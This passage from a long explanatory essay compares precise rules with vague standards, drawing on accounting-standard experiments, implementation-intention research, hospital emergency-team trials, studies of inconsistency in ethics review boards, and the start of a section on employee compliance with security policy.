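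This would reconcile the accounting result with the traffic-light experiment. Nobody was going to question the people who moved on yellow, so they could use the ambiguity as an excuse. CFOs expect auditors and regulators to examine their choices, so ambiguity takes away a defence. The effect of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, is consistent with this. A strong committee made CFOs less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one, perhaps because the CFOs were already being careful.

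A partial replication makes the explanation less certain. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues gave the lease case to 135 experienced finance staff, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh. The company in the case was just short of its earnings forecast and could meet it by reporting an operating lease. Its executives received shares as pay. Half the participants read that the executives could sell these shares at any time, and the other half read that they had to hold them for at least five years. Participants then marked their choice from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease), so a higher score means more cautious reporting.

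| Wording of the lease standard | Average score when executives could sell shares at any time | Average score when executives had to hold shares for five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| "The major part" of the asset's life | 6.93 | 5.09 |
| At least 75% of the asset's life | 5.60 | 6.39 |

Executives reported more cautiously under the vaguer wording when they could sell their shares immediately, as in 2011, but less cautiously when they had to hold them. This reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the two differences behind it are each about 1.3 points. Based on the published averages and spreads, neither is significant on its own in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that incentives change the effect of vague wording than that they reverse it.

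Hunter and colleagues also asked what had influenced each decision. When executives could sell at any time, participants with the vague standard rated the wish to avoid second-guessing at 5.43 out of 10, and those with the exact rule rated it at 5.69. Worry about second-guessing did not account for the choices in any condition. The evidence for this explanation therefore comes mainly from the 2011 study. People may not report their motives accurately, but the theory predicts a difference in worry that did not appear in the replication.

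The wording may be part of the explanation. When Hunter and colleagues asked what minimum percentage "the major part" meant, participants who had worked with the vague standard gave an average of 63%, and those who had worked with the exact rule gave 68%. Both figures are below the exact rule's 75%, so the vague phrase set a stricter limit than the number did. In the theory of shared bias, this means the phrase moved the average cut-off towards caution. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern of results remained when the researchers allowed for each person's reading of the phrase. The phrase "reasonable risk" could just as easily move people's limits the other way.

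Other accounting experiments mostly agree with the 2011 finding. In one that Hunter and colleagues describe, Peytcheva (2018) showed people a picture that can look like either a duck or a rabbit and gave them a financial reason to call it a rabbit. The type of guideline made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was more ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under principles than under rules.

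Outside the laboratory, companies can design a transaction to fall just within an exact limit before any accountant has to classify it. Imhoff and Thomas (1988) found that after an American standard moved capital leases from the footnotes onto the balance sheet, companies that had relied heavily on these leases cut them sharply and took on more operating leases. The CFOs in the experiments received a finished contract, but a real company can ask the lessor for one that lasts 74% of the asset's life. The experiments leave out this kind of avoidance, so they may understate the advantage of a vaguer standard.

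The fear of second-guessing may also be greater than the actual risk. *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* describes an experiment that varied both the standard and how aggressively the client had reported. An imprecise standard led to more second-guessing of auditors than a precise one when the client's reporting was conservative, but less when it was aggressive. Once executives learned this, a vague standard might restrain them less. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, used a mathematical model and found that the case for principles also depends on how heavy the penalties are, because principles produce more relevant reports but are harder to enforce.

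A company that tells its project teams to keep risks "reasonable" can expect them to be as cautious as the CFOs only if they believe that somebody competent will later ask them to justify what they did. Without that expectation, the teams are more like the people at the yellow light.

### If-then plans that people make for themselves

The evidence for if-then instructions is strongest when the same person writes the instruction and carries it out. Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention. For example, someone who wants to take a daily pill decides, "If I have finished breakfast, then I will take the pill", instead of just intending to take it. The plan links the action to a moment that is easy to notice, so the person does not have to remember the goal or debate it again each morning.

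*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) updated the analysis with 642 tests. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 for different kinds of outcome, so at the lower end the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal and when they rehearsed the plan.

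These conditions often don't hold when an organisation writes the trigger. The person who plans to take a pill after breakfast chose the goal, will notice when breakfast ends, takes the pill and gets the benefit. In a company, a policy team may write a release rule, an engineer may be the first to see the flaw, a security manager may have to order the delay, and a product group will lose the revenue. The engineer may never have wanted the rule, and may expect trouble for reporting the flaw. An if-then plan helps people who mean to act but might forget or put it off. The usual difficulty with a safety trigger is that someone has noticed it has been met and would prefer not to act, and an if-then plan does little about that.

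### Emergency teams and fixed calling criteria

Hospitals have tested an organisational trigger on a large scale. Patients on general wards often deteriorate visibly before a cardiac arrest, but the nurses who record the warning signs have not always had the authority to act on them. According to *Rapid response systems*, hospitals traditionally passed such problems up through levels of seniority, and formal consultations between specialists could take hours or even days. In 1989 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney introduced a medical emergency team, a group of critical-care staff who come to the ward as soon as somebody calls. Ward staff use fixed criteria to decide when to call.

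The MERIT trial tested this system in 23 Australian hospitals. The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. Staff at the 12 hospitals were to call if a patient had any of these signs:

- a threatened airway
- a breathing rate below 5 or above 36 a minute
- a pulse below 40 or above 140 a minute
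- a systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, below 90
- a sudden fall in consciousness, or repeated or prolonged seizures

Staff could also call for any patient who seriously worried them. That last criterion is a standard, so the system combined exact triggers with a loose one for cases that did not meet the numerical thresholds.

The researchers collected data for two months before the change. They then spent four months teaching staff at the 12 hospitals about the system and followed all 23 hospitals for six months while the system operated. The control hospitals kept their ordinary cardiac arrest teams, and nobody publicised the study there. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. The table gives the results for the final six months.

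| Per 1,000 admissions | Control hospitals | Hospitals with emergency teams | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Main combined outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.64 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.74 |
| Unplanned intensive-care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

The system nearly tripled the number of calls but made no detectable difference to patients. If the teams had no effect, more than half of such trials would still show a difference at least this large by chance.

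Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. A commentary on the trial, *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?*, gives this low rate as one possible reason for the null result. It adds that 23 hospitals may have been too few to detect a benefit, and that more sensitive criteria or more frequent checks might have found more patients at risk.

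Missed calls would have made any benefit harder to see. Suppose staff call for 30% of the patients who are about to have a serious event, and the team prevents half of those events. The total then falls by only 15%, from 5.86 per 1,000 admissions to about 5.0. The trial was unlikely to detect a change of that size, because rates in individual hospitals ranged from 1.3 to 15.0 during the same six months. MERIT therefore does not settle whether a prompt call saves lives, but it shows that publishing criteria and providing four months of education did not get staff to make most of the calls.

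The outcome measure may also have hidden some good decisions, because it counted an unplanned admission to intensive care as a bad event even when a team was right to move a deteriorating patient there. But the trial found no clear difference in cardiac arrests or unexpected deaths either, and those measures do not have this problem.

In *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009), some of the same investigators re-examined the data for individual hospitals. They found that hospitals that started with more bad events improved more after introducing a team. Each extra event per 1,000 admissions in the first two months was associated with a further fall of 0.59. One hospital went from 15.4 events to 5.9 and another from 19.8 to 12.4. The control hospitals showed no comparable straight-line relationship for the combined outcome,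 which suggests that the teams may have helped where there was most to prevent.

Chance is another possible explanation. Two months is a short time, and a hospital that has an unusually bad two months will probably do better afterwards whatever it changes. The straight line that Chen and colleagues fitted also predicts that hospitals starting below about 4.7 events would get worse after introducing a team. Random variation would produce that result, but it is hard to see why a team would. For cardiac arrests, the control hospitals showed the same pattern as the hospitals that introduced teams. When the researchers divided the hospitals at the median starting rate, they found no significant benefit from the teams in either half.

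The figures for individual hospitals also show why a trial needed control hospitals. The combined outcome improved in 8 of the 11 hospitals without a new team, and in only 6 of the 12 with one. With every hospital counted equally, the average fall was 1.2 events per 1,000 admissions without a team and 1.3 with one. A before-and-after study in one of the eight control hospitals that improved would have found an improvement, and researchers might have attributed it to whatever the hospital had recently introduced.

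MERIT did not compare vague wording with specific wording. The 12 hospitals received a new team, permission to call it, a list of criteria and an education programme all at once, so nobody can say how much of the rise in calls came from the list. A fairer test of wording would give every hospital the same team, then give half of them the list and tell the other half only to call "when a patient is deteriorating".

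### Missed calls and scoring systems since MERIT

Later studies suggest that the number of calls matters. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports that long-term mortality among these surgical patients fell at one Australian hospital after it introduced its team. The team received 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times the rate in MERIT. The hospital spent 12 months on education and preparation, compared with four in MERIT. However, patients recovering from major surgery probably need more calls than the average admission, and the study had no control hospitals.

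*Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality across a major metropolitan health network* likewise links the teams to lower mortality after two years of service, and cites earlier work in which hospitals with more frequent calls had larger reductions in cardiac arrests. This would be expected if staff need time to learn to use a trigger. But a hospital that persuades nurses to call more often is probably improving other parts of its care too. Many hospitals introduced teams before the evidence was settled. By 2005, the year MERIT reported, about 60% of hospitals with an intensive care unit in Australia and New Zealand already had one.

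Missed and late calls remained common. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) examined 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital between 2013 and 2015 and found that staff had failed to respond properly to the criteria in 22.1% of them. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* gives a general figure of about 22% of calls and links these failures to a higher risk of death or unplanned intensive care.

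The later studies started from calls that somebody eventually made, so they mainly count delays and leave out patients for whom nobody ever called. Their figures are therefore not evidence of a great improvement on MERIT, where staff called for only 30% of a group of patients who met the criteria. To find the missing calls, an auditor has to start from the records of all patients and look for those who met the criteria.

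According to *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, a trigger can fail because staff do not detect an abnormal sign, do not record it, or record it but do not act. A bedside monitor may solve the detection problem without helping a nurse who is afraid to bother a senior doctor. The same review reports that nurses' seniority and experience may affect how often they call or delay. Formal permission to call is therefore not always enough. At the Austin Hospital in Melbourne, any member of staff can call the team, according to *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests in a teaching hospital*, but a junior nurse may still hesitate to bypass a doctor.

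Many hospitals now use what *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems in Managing Deteriorating Patients* calls track and trigger systems, which combine regular measurements with set responses. One kind adds up points for several signs instead of waiting for one of them to cross a limit. A patient with a pulse of 130, a breathing rate of 30 and a systolic blood pressure of 95 is probably very ill, but none of these readings would have required a call under the MERIT criteria. A score can catch this combination, but it also gives staff more to measure, add up and write down, and the trigger can fail at any of these steps before anybody has to make a decision.

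More sensitive criteria also produce more false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients are heading for a crisis, and that a score flags 18 of them along with 5% of the other 980. Staff then receive 67 alerts, and 49 of them, nearly three quarters, are for patients who would have been fine. Nurses who remember recent unnecessary calls may start deciding for themselves which alerts justify one. The decision would then depend again on who was on duty, even though the written trigger was as exact as before.

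Tiered charts are one response to this problem. With these charts, staff call the emergency team only for the worst readings and use a less disruptive response, such as a review by the ward doctor, for milder signs. Doctors can also change the limits for an individual patient. This is sensible for somebody whose blood pressure is always low, because the standard limit would trigger needless calls every day. But changing the limits also lets a busy ward stop an alarm without treating its cause. An auditor cannot tell which has happened from a fall in calls alone, and would have to read the doctors' reasons for each change and check what happened to the patients.

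## Ethics review boards: observed decisions under broad criteria

Institutional review boards have a binding veto over research but apply broad criteria, so in theory they should be more likely to refuse studies arbitrarily than to be ignored. Researchers have tested this by asking board chairs to rate identical procedures, following single protocols through many boards, and recording boards at work.

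### The words boards have to apply

The Common Rule requires a review board to find that a study's risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to subjects and the importance of what researchers can expect to learn. The regulation prescribes no method for this comparison, and Coleman (2003) observed in *Rationalizing Risk Assessment in Human Subject Research* that each board member is free to interpret "reasonable" as he or she sees fit. The board must also find that the researchers have minimised the risks, will choose subjects fairly, and have adequate plans for consent, safety monitoring, privacy and the protection of vulnerable people. These criteria were still in force in mid-July 2026, according to the Justice Department's version of the rule in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*.

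Under the definition of minimal risk, boards compare a study's risks with those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine examinations, but the definition doesn't specify whose daily life. In 2005 a federal advisory committee recommended that, for children, boards use the daily lives of "normal, average, healthy children living in safe environments", according to *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011).

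When a study offers children no direct benefit, whether a board may approve it depends largely on the risk category. A board may approve the study if the risk is minimal. If the risk is a "minor increase over minimal risk", the board may approve it only if it is likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the children have. If the risk is greater than that, the board can only refer the study to HHS, which consults a panel of experts and invites public comment before deciding. The regulation does not define "minor increase".

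### How 188 chairs rated the same procedures

Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 US boards in 2002 and asked them to put a series of procedures into these three categories (*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, 2004). The chairs had to imagine a healthy 11-year-old undergoing each procedure purely for research. The table gives some of their answers; the remaining chairs did not give a rating.

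| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| One dose of an antibiotic with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 3% | 12% | 82% |

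Most chairs agreed about the blood draw and the lumbar puncture, but they disagreed widely about the procedures in between, as they would if each had a different cut-off. Two randomly picked chairs who rated the allergy test would have chosen different categories 64% of the time.

The chairs' different risk ratings would change what a board could do. For children with the condition under study, 66% of chairs put the allergy test in a category that a board could approve, and 27% put it in one that a board could not. For children with no relevant condition, a board could approve the test only as minimal risk, so the ratings of 23% of chairs would allow approval and those of 70% would not.

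The antibiotic question is a purer test, because the chairs were told the exact probability of death, 1 in 100,000, and that the drug had no other adverse effects. Even so, 37% said a board could approve the study and 59% said it could not. Shah and colleagues suggested that the majority had overestimated the danger, since a child's risk of dying on one rush-hour car trip across town is about the same. That estimate of the car risk looks far too high. It implies that a child who made two such trips on each of 180 school days would have a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 280, many times the actual death rate of American schoolchildren from all causes. Since the majority may have been right about the antibiotic, the survey is better evidence that chairs judge the same risk inconsistently than that they tend to overestimate it.

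Some of the variation followed characteristics of the chairs rather than of the child or the procedure. Chairs who relied on the federal definition of minimal risk rated several procedures as riskier than other chairs did, while older chairs rated several as less risky. More specific guidance did not always remove the variation. A federal guidebook instructed boards not to count payment as a benefit of taking part, but 10% of chairs counted it as a direct benefit to the child.

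The survey probably overstates how much whole boards differ. The chairs answered alone, by telephone and without a full protocol, whereas a board votes after a discussion. Among the chairs who rated the allergy test, 29% judged it to be beyond a board's power, so two chosen at random would disagree on that point 41% of the time. If five such people voted independently by majority, the board would reach that verdict 15% of the time, and two boards would disagree 26% of the time. This reduction depends on members judging independently. According to Coleman, boards often give a protocol to one or two primary reviewers and adopt their recommendation without further discussion, so the result depends on who those reviewers are.

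### One protocol before many boards

In studies of real protocols, boards disagreed more over the terms of the research than over whether it could go ahead. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman and colleagues, 2001) compared 16 boards that reviewed the same trial of two ways to ventilate patients with acute lung injury. One board waived the requirement for informed consent, five allowed people to consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to enrol. Stair and colleagues (2001) followed another protocol through 44 boards, all of which eventually approved it.

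In the wider literature too, boards rarely disagree about whether to approve a protocol. Of 26 published comparisons from the United States and Europe, only five reported that some boards approved a protocol that others rejected. All 26 reported differences in the clarifications and changes that boards asked for, on subjects including consent, recruitment and the science itself. The claim that boards are arbitrary is therefore much better supported for their requests than for their rejections.

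Final approvals can conceal some disagreement. Coleman describes "IRB shopping", in which researchers submit a protocol to another board after one has rejected it. A count of the boards that eventually approved a study omits studies that researchers abandoned. Boards may also be unusually likely to approve protocols for large trials, because experts have often already reviewed them for a federal funder.

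In the United Kingdom, Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared decisions on 18 applications, each reviewed independently by three committees. The committees were consistent on 11 and inconsistent on 7. The kappa statistic, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.286. This estimate is very imprecise because there were so few applications, and its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.73. The researchers chose the applications deliberately, so seven in 18 is not an estimate of how often British committees disagree.

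Review boards can agree completely on easy cases. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed a low-risk study of ways to improve care at 14 hospitals. Thirteen arranged their own review and one accepted another board's approval. None of the reviews required a change to the protocol or the consent form. The same broad Common Rule wording applied to this study and to the ventilator trial, so broad wording does not produce disagreement about every project. To learn how consistent its own reviewers are, a company would have to test them on borderline projects.

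A single board's objection can delay a study even after many other boards have approved it. Levine and colleagues describe a trial testing whether oral insulin could prevent type 1 diabetes in children at high risk. The coordinating university's board and 13 others had approved it when another board objected. That board doubted that healthy children at high risk had a "condition", and argued that if they did, the sugar in a screening test would be dangerous. It planned to send the study to HHS. The local researcher replied that a 35-kilogram child would drink 61 grams of glucose in the test, slightly less than the amount in a medium orange drink from McDonald's. The board approved the study six months after first receiving it.

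A federal advisory body had already proposed example risk ratings that classed this sugar test as minimal risk. These ratings were only advice, and they did not address the term "condition", which the objecting board was also unsure about. A more specific answer can therefore exist without settling a decision, although one board's behaviour cannot show how often this happens.

### What boards left out of their discussions

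A review board can ignore part of its own mandate. *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) examined whether boards did so, using recordings of 20 meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009. The researchers read each application, noted which relevant approval criteria it did not adequately address, and then checked whether the board had discussed them.

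| Criterion | Reviews in which it needed discussion | Reviews that omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparison of risks and benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risks | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |

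The boards failed to mention the balance of risks and benefits, the central test of the Common Rule, in more than half of the 91 reviews where it needed discussion. Yet they questioned informed consent or asked for changes to it in 92 of 104 protocols. If the 91 reviews all came from those 104 protocols, the boards raised consent in at least 40 protocols without mentioning whether the risks were worth taking. They therefore neglected one criterion and intervened heavily on another in the same meetings, and very probably in the same reviews.

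Members may have thought about a question without discussing it in the meeting, for instance if they had read the application beforehand and considered the balance of risks and benefits obviously acceptable. The results also depend on the researchers' judgement of which applications had left a criterion unresolved. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* quotes Lidz as describing the discussions as thoughtful and serious, though they "sometimes don't cover everything". However, about half of the boards his team approached refused to take part, and those that agreed were at leading institutions, so boards elsewhere may leave out more.

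An obvious explanation for the pattern is the wording of the rules. The Common Rule lists the elements that a consent form must contain, so a reviewer can check the form for missing elements. The rule has no comparable list for deciding whether a risk is reasonable. Members with limited time might spend it on checking the consent form. The form is also easier to correct than the design of a study, and a board member without medical training can edit it.

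The regulation's list of basic elements did not ensure that consent forms were complete. In the ventilator trial, only 3 of the 16 approved forms contained every element. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. Silverman and colleagues also found that the forms' reading level ranged from about US eighth grade to beyond twelfth grade. Boards can evidently spend a lot of time on a topic with specific requirements and still approve documents that do not meet them.

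Differences between the other criteria also suggest that vagueness alone doesn't explain the omissions. "Minimise the risks" is hardly more precise than "risks must be reasonable", but boards omitted the first in 21% of relevant reviews and the second in 57%. Board members may find it easier to suggest an extra blood test or a lower dose than to tell a colleague that a study isn't worth doing.

### Removing easy cases from full review

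Regulators can reduce the burden of a broad standard by applying it to fewer studies. The 2018 requirements, a revision of the Common Rule, expanded the categories of research exempt from ordinary review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), for example, researchers can often have consenting adults play an online game or solve puzzles without ordinary board review. Some exempt studies involving sensitive information still need a limited check by the board. The revision also reduced yearly re-examination of approved studies. For some studies that no longer need full yearly review, Columbia University's *The Revised Common Rule* requires only a brief progress report, which staff handle administratively.

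Somebody still has to decide which studies qualify for an exemption. The one for games and puzzles applies only if the task is harmless and the researcher has no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. Those conditions are standards, even though they determine whether a rule applies. *Exemptions and Institutional Review Board Review* (2020) notes that boards can find it difficult to apply the least burdensome level of review.

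When federal officials turned the choice of review level into decision charts, boards' choices often matched the charts. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) compared the charts with the level of review that 313 approved protocols had received. For the 140 protocols that went to a full board, the charts agreed 97.8% of the time. The chairs agreed far less over allergy tests, but that question was also harder. Full boards in the 2020 study seldom reviewed a protocol that the charts would have sent to a lighter process, but the comparison didn't test whether they reached the right decision about the risks.

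*Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019) surveyed boards before the revision took effect, to provide a baseline for measuring changes in attitudes under the new rules. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers would need to compare what boards demanded of similar studies before and after the change. They would also have to allow for the mix of cases, because a board that no longer sees easy studies will disagree more often with other boards even if its members judge exactly as before.

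### One board for many sites

Boards cannot disagree about a study if only one of them reviews it. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and the revised Common Rule now generally require a single board for research at several US sites. This system can handle a large volume of work, though it also requires many agreements between institutions and boards. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that one network's single boards had supported more than 70 studies through over 800 agreements by which institutions relied on them, or about 11 agreements to arrange for each study.

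*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* reports that many of the expected benefits have yet to appear, and that many investigators and institutional offices think the single IRB requirement has shifted the burden or even increased it. Anecdotes suggest that studies may start sooner, but institutions do not yet have systems to test this routinely. A hospital that no longer conducts its own ethics review still has to tell the central board about local conditions and check that its staff are trained.

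When each site had its own board, an unusually strict board delayed only one site, and an unusually lenient one put patients at risk at only one site. With a single board, either would set the terms for every site. The outcome still depends on which board receives the protocol, but no other board reviews it, so there are no differing decisions to show this. Similarly, if a company sent all its safety decisions to one senior reviewer, they would look consistent even if another reviewer would have decided differently.

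Many single boards have refused to let outside researchers study them directly. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers asked 49 of them for permission to observe their meetings or interview their staff. Only 20 agreed to any part of the study. Seven of the 30 commercial boards took part, and the four largest declined. Some administrators said their company's owners saw no business advantage in taking part.

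### Checking demands against the criteria

Critics had accused review boards of imposing requirements that went beyond the approval criteria. In a National Cancer Institute study, Rooney, Covington and colleagues (2019) used a coding tool to classify 1,049 demands that the institute's newest central board had made in 51 letters about 30 protocols. The board approved all 30, but only after making an average of 35 demands on each, so its approval rate alone would have shown almost none of its influence.

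A tool that requires reviewers to link each demand to a criterion should expose demands that rest only on personal taste, such as a preferred style of writing. It is less useful when the criterion is broad. "Risks to subjects are minimized" could justify almost any extra precaution, so two boards might make opposite demands and both link them to that criterion. Anyone using the tool to detect arbitrariness would also have to find out whether another board would have made the same demand.

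England tests this more directly with an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate, in which the authority coordinating the country's 67 committees gives several of them the same project and compares their minutes. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) describe the exercise and propose a consistency score based on the share of themes in the minutes that count as main themes. The exercise is close to a noise audit and would work just as well for a security team. But the score needs careful interpretation, because a committee that notices a real danger the others missed will make the group look less consistent.

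Another British project tried to speed up decisions by giving six committees an ethics officer. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* reports that these committees gave a favourable opinion to 33% of applications both before and during the project, while the share at 18 comparison committees fell from 29% to 26%. The relative improvement of three percentage points could be due to chance, since the six committees considered only 192 applications during the project.

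### Whether boards should follow precedent

Coleman blamed inconsistency on boards reasoning like juries in negligence trials, which also have to decide whether somebody took a reasonable risk. Jurors deliberate in private, give no reasons and do not learn what other juries decided in similar cases. The law tolerates this in a jury because it disbands after one trial. Coleman argued that a review board should work more like a court, since it sits for years, sees similar protocols repeatedly and can require changes before anybody has been hurt.

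Under his proposal, boards would write opinions and store them in a searchable database. A board rating a new procedure could compare its risk with that of procedures boards had already rated. Members would find this easier than deciding from first principles what counts as minimal risk. A lay member who doubted the primary reviewer could point to an earlier case. Boards could also learn from each other's mistakes. After a patient with schizophrenia killed himself in a study that had taken patients off their medication, some boards began requiring such studies to keep patients in hospital.

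Coleman wanted other boards' decisions to carry persuasive weight only, because if they were binding, the first board to meet a question would settle it for everyone. A board that departed from its own past approach would have to explain why. An appeal panel could make binding decisions, but it would have to review some approvals as well as refusals, for instance whenever enough board members had dissented, because researchers would appeal only refusals. He wanted federal agencies to write rules for questions that arise often, concern the public and do not depend on local facts. These conditions are close to those under which Kaplow favours writing a rule in advance.

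He also noticed that a board must give its reasons for rejecting or changing a study but usually need not explain an approval, although only approved studies can harm anyone. A corporate safety team would create the same imbalance if it wrote a memo for each objection but only ticked a box for each release.

Precedent has drawbacks that Coleman accepted. Boards rely heavily on unpaid members, so somebody would have to pay staff to write the opinions and search for old ones. Staff who feared lawsuits might write uninformative opinions. Reviewers might match cases on superficial features, such as the name of a procedure, and miss a difference in the patients. Although precedent reduces noise, an early mistake could spread through the database and become an error that boards share.

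Some institutions use milder versions of recorded precedent. At Ohio State University, a policy committee discusses widespread inconsistencies between the university's boards and decides how they should handle the issue in future, according to Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*. The accrediting body AAHRPP expects written procedures to explain how an institution interprets key regulatory terms, according to its *Use of the Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation*. Both practices turn part of a standard into local rules, which should make boards within one institution decide more alike but could leave two universities with different written interpretations. Boards already tend to follow their own past decisions, as Stark observed, so the main gain from writing them down may be that outsiders can challenge them. This remains untested, because nobody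 has compared boards that use recorded precedents with similar boards that do not.

In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019) defend discretion, with safeguards to make it more consistent. They describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" for anyone who must regularly make complicated moral decisions. A fixed procedure will produce consistent answers but leave out morally relevant facts, while discretion lets decision-makers consider those facts but makes their answers less consistent. They compare ethics review with criminal sentencing, where a fixed penalty may treat two offenders equally despite important differences in what they did.

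Their argument is strongest where the cases, or the communities researchers will recruit from, differ. A board in a city with many recent immigrants may have good reason to demand a different consent process. The argument does little to justify the differences among the 188 chairs, who heard identical descriptions of an imaginary child and had no local facts to consider. Coleman similarly argued that local knowledge can matter for recruitment and consent, but that the chance of a drug causing a painful rash rarely depends on the region. On that view, some of the variation over telephone consent in the ventilator trial might be legitimate, but the missing elements in the consent forms would be harder to justify.

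The two positions also overlap. Coleman's boards would still use judgement, and they could depart from an earlier decision as long as they recognised the departure and gave a reason. That would preserve most of what Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan want from discretion. They would disagree with Coleman about a federal rule that fixed the rating of a common procedure in advance, if the rule allowed no exception for an unusual child.

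The specialists whom Levine and colleagues brought together in 2008 wanted more uniform decisions without rewriting the definition of minimal risk. They feared that a more precise definition would be too rigid and that Congress might politicise it. They preferred that professional societies publish guidance on common procedures instead. Only 28 of the 55 participants who responded to the draft approved it, while 25 abstained and 2 dissented. Many of the supporters were researchers, who had an interest in faster approval.

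Demand for clearer guidance also exists outside the United States. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 86% of researchers and 89% of committee members thought new guidelines could improve committees' decisions. Only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted every site to keep its own review. These figures show that both groups are dissatisfied with the review process, but not that guidelines would produce better decisions.

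### Whether vague wording is the cause

Nearly all the American studies compare boards that work under the same text. They can show that people apply a broad standard differently, but they include no boards working under a more exact text for comparison. Any difference between two boards could come from their members' training, their workload, their local population or the quality of the application. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports, for example, that the boards followed different procedures when they reviewed the same study of brain injuries. The researchers thought this was probably due to differences in national law and how countries applied it, but they could not always identify the cause.

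Enforcement is another possible explanation for what happens in American meetings. The rare federal inspections concentrate on documents, according to Coleman, so a board has a reason to spend its time on consent forms, whatever the standard for reasonable risk. Colleagues' complaints may also push boards toward approval, since a researcher will protest when a study is rejected, but nobody is likely to protest that one was approved too easily. Both pressures could remain even if the government replaced "reasonable" with a number.

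The evidence on specific requirements is mixed. In nearly every full-board case, boards chose the level of review that the decision charts called for, but most of the consent forms in the ventilator trial lacked elements from an explicit list. A board that makes dozens of other demands may not check the forms against the list. Nicholls and colleagues found 26 studies that compared boards' performance with an existing standard or law, and several of these reported that boards interpreted and applied the same guidelines differently.

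An experiment could separate the effect of wording from these other influences. Researchers would write applications that include several borderline procedures and randomly assign boards to use either the present definition of minimal risk or a list of rated examples. They would then compare the boards' demands and votes. Some applications should contain a hidden but serious danger that the list does not cover, because otherwise the list might seem better simply for making boards agree. Boards would also need to believe that the applications were real. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* shows that this is practical. In that study, English researchers sent an identical application to several committees whose chairs had agreed to a comparison, without telling the members which application it was.

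## Security teams: general duties and fixed triggers

Unlike a review board, a corporate security team usually answers to executives who can overrule it, and it writes policies for thousands of colleagues it cannot watch. Security research has therefore focused more on instructions that employees ignore than on vetoes that vary by reviewer.

### How employees respond to security policy

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The answers depended mainly on how much effort compliance took, how much employees expected it to take, and how much good it seemed to do. Beautement and colleagues compared people's tolerance for this effort to a financial budget. Every extra password or delay uses up some of that tolerance, which limits what the company's security measures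 can achieve.

If this is right, a security team's rules compete for employees' effort, and a new rule that would be worthwhile on its own may take effort away from a more important one. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards included the work of writing and applying an instruction, but a company with 10,000 employees also has to count the work of obeying it. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this idea, but not to measure how much effort anyone will put into complying.

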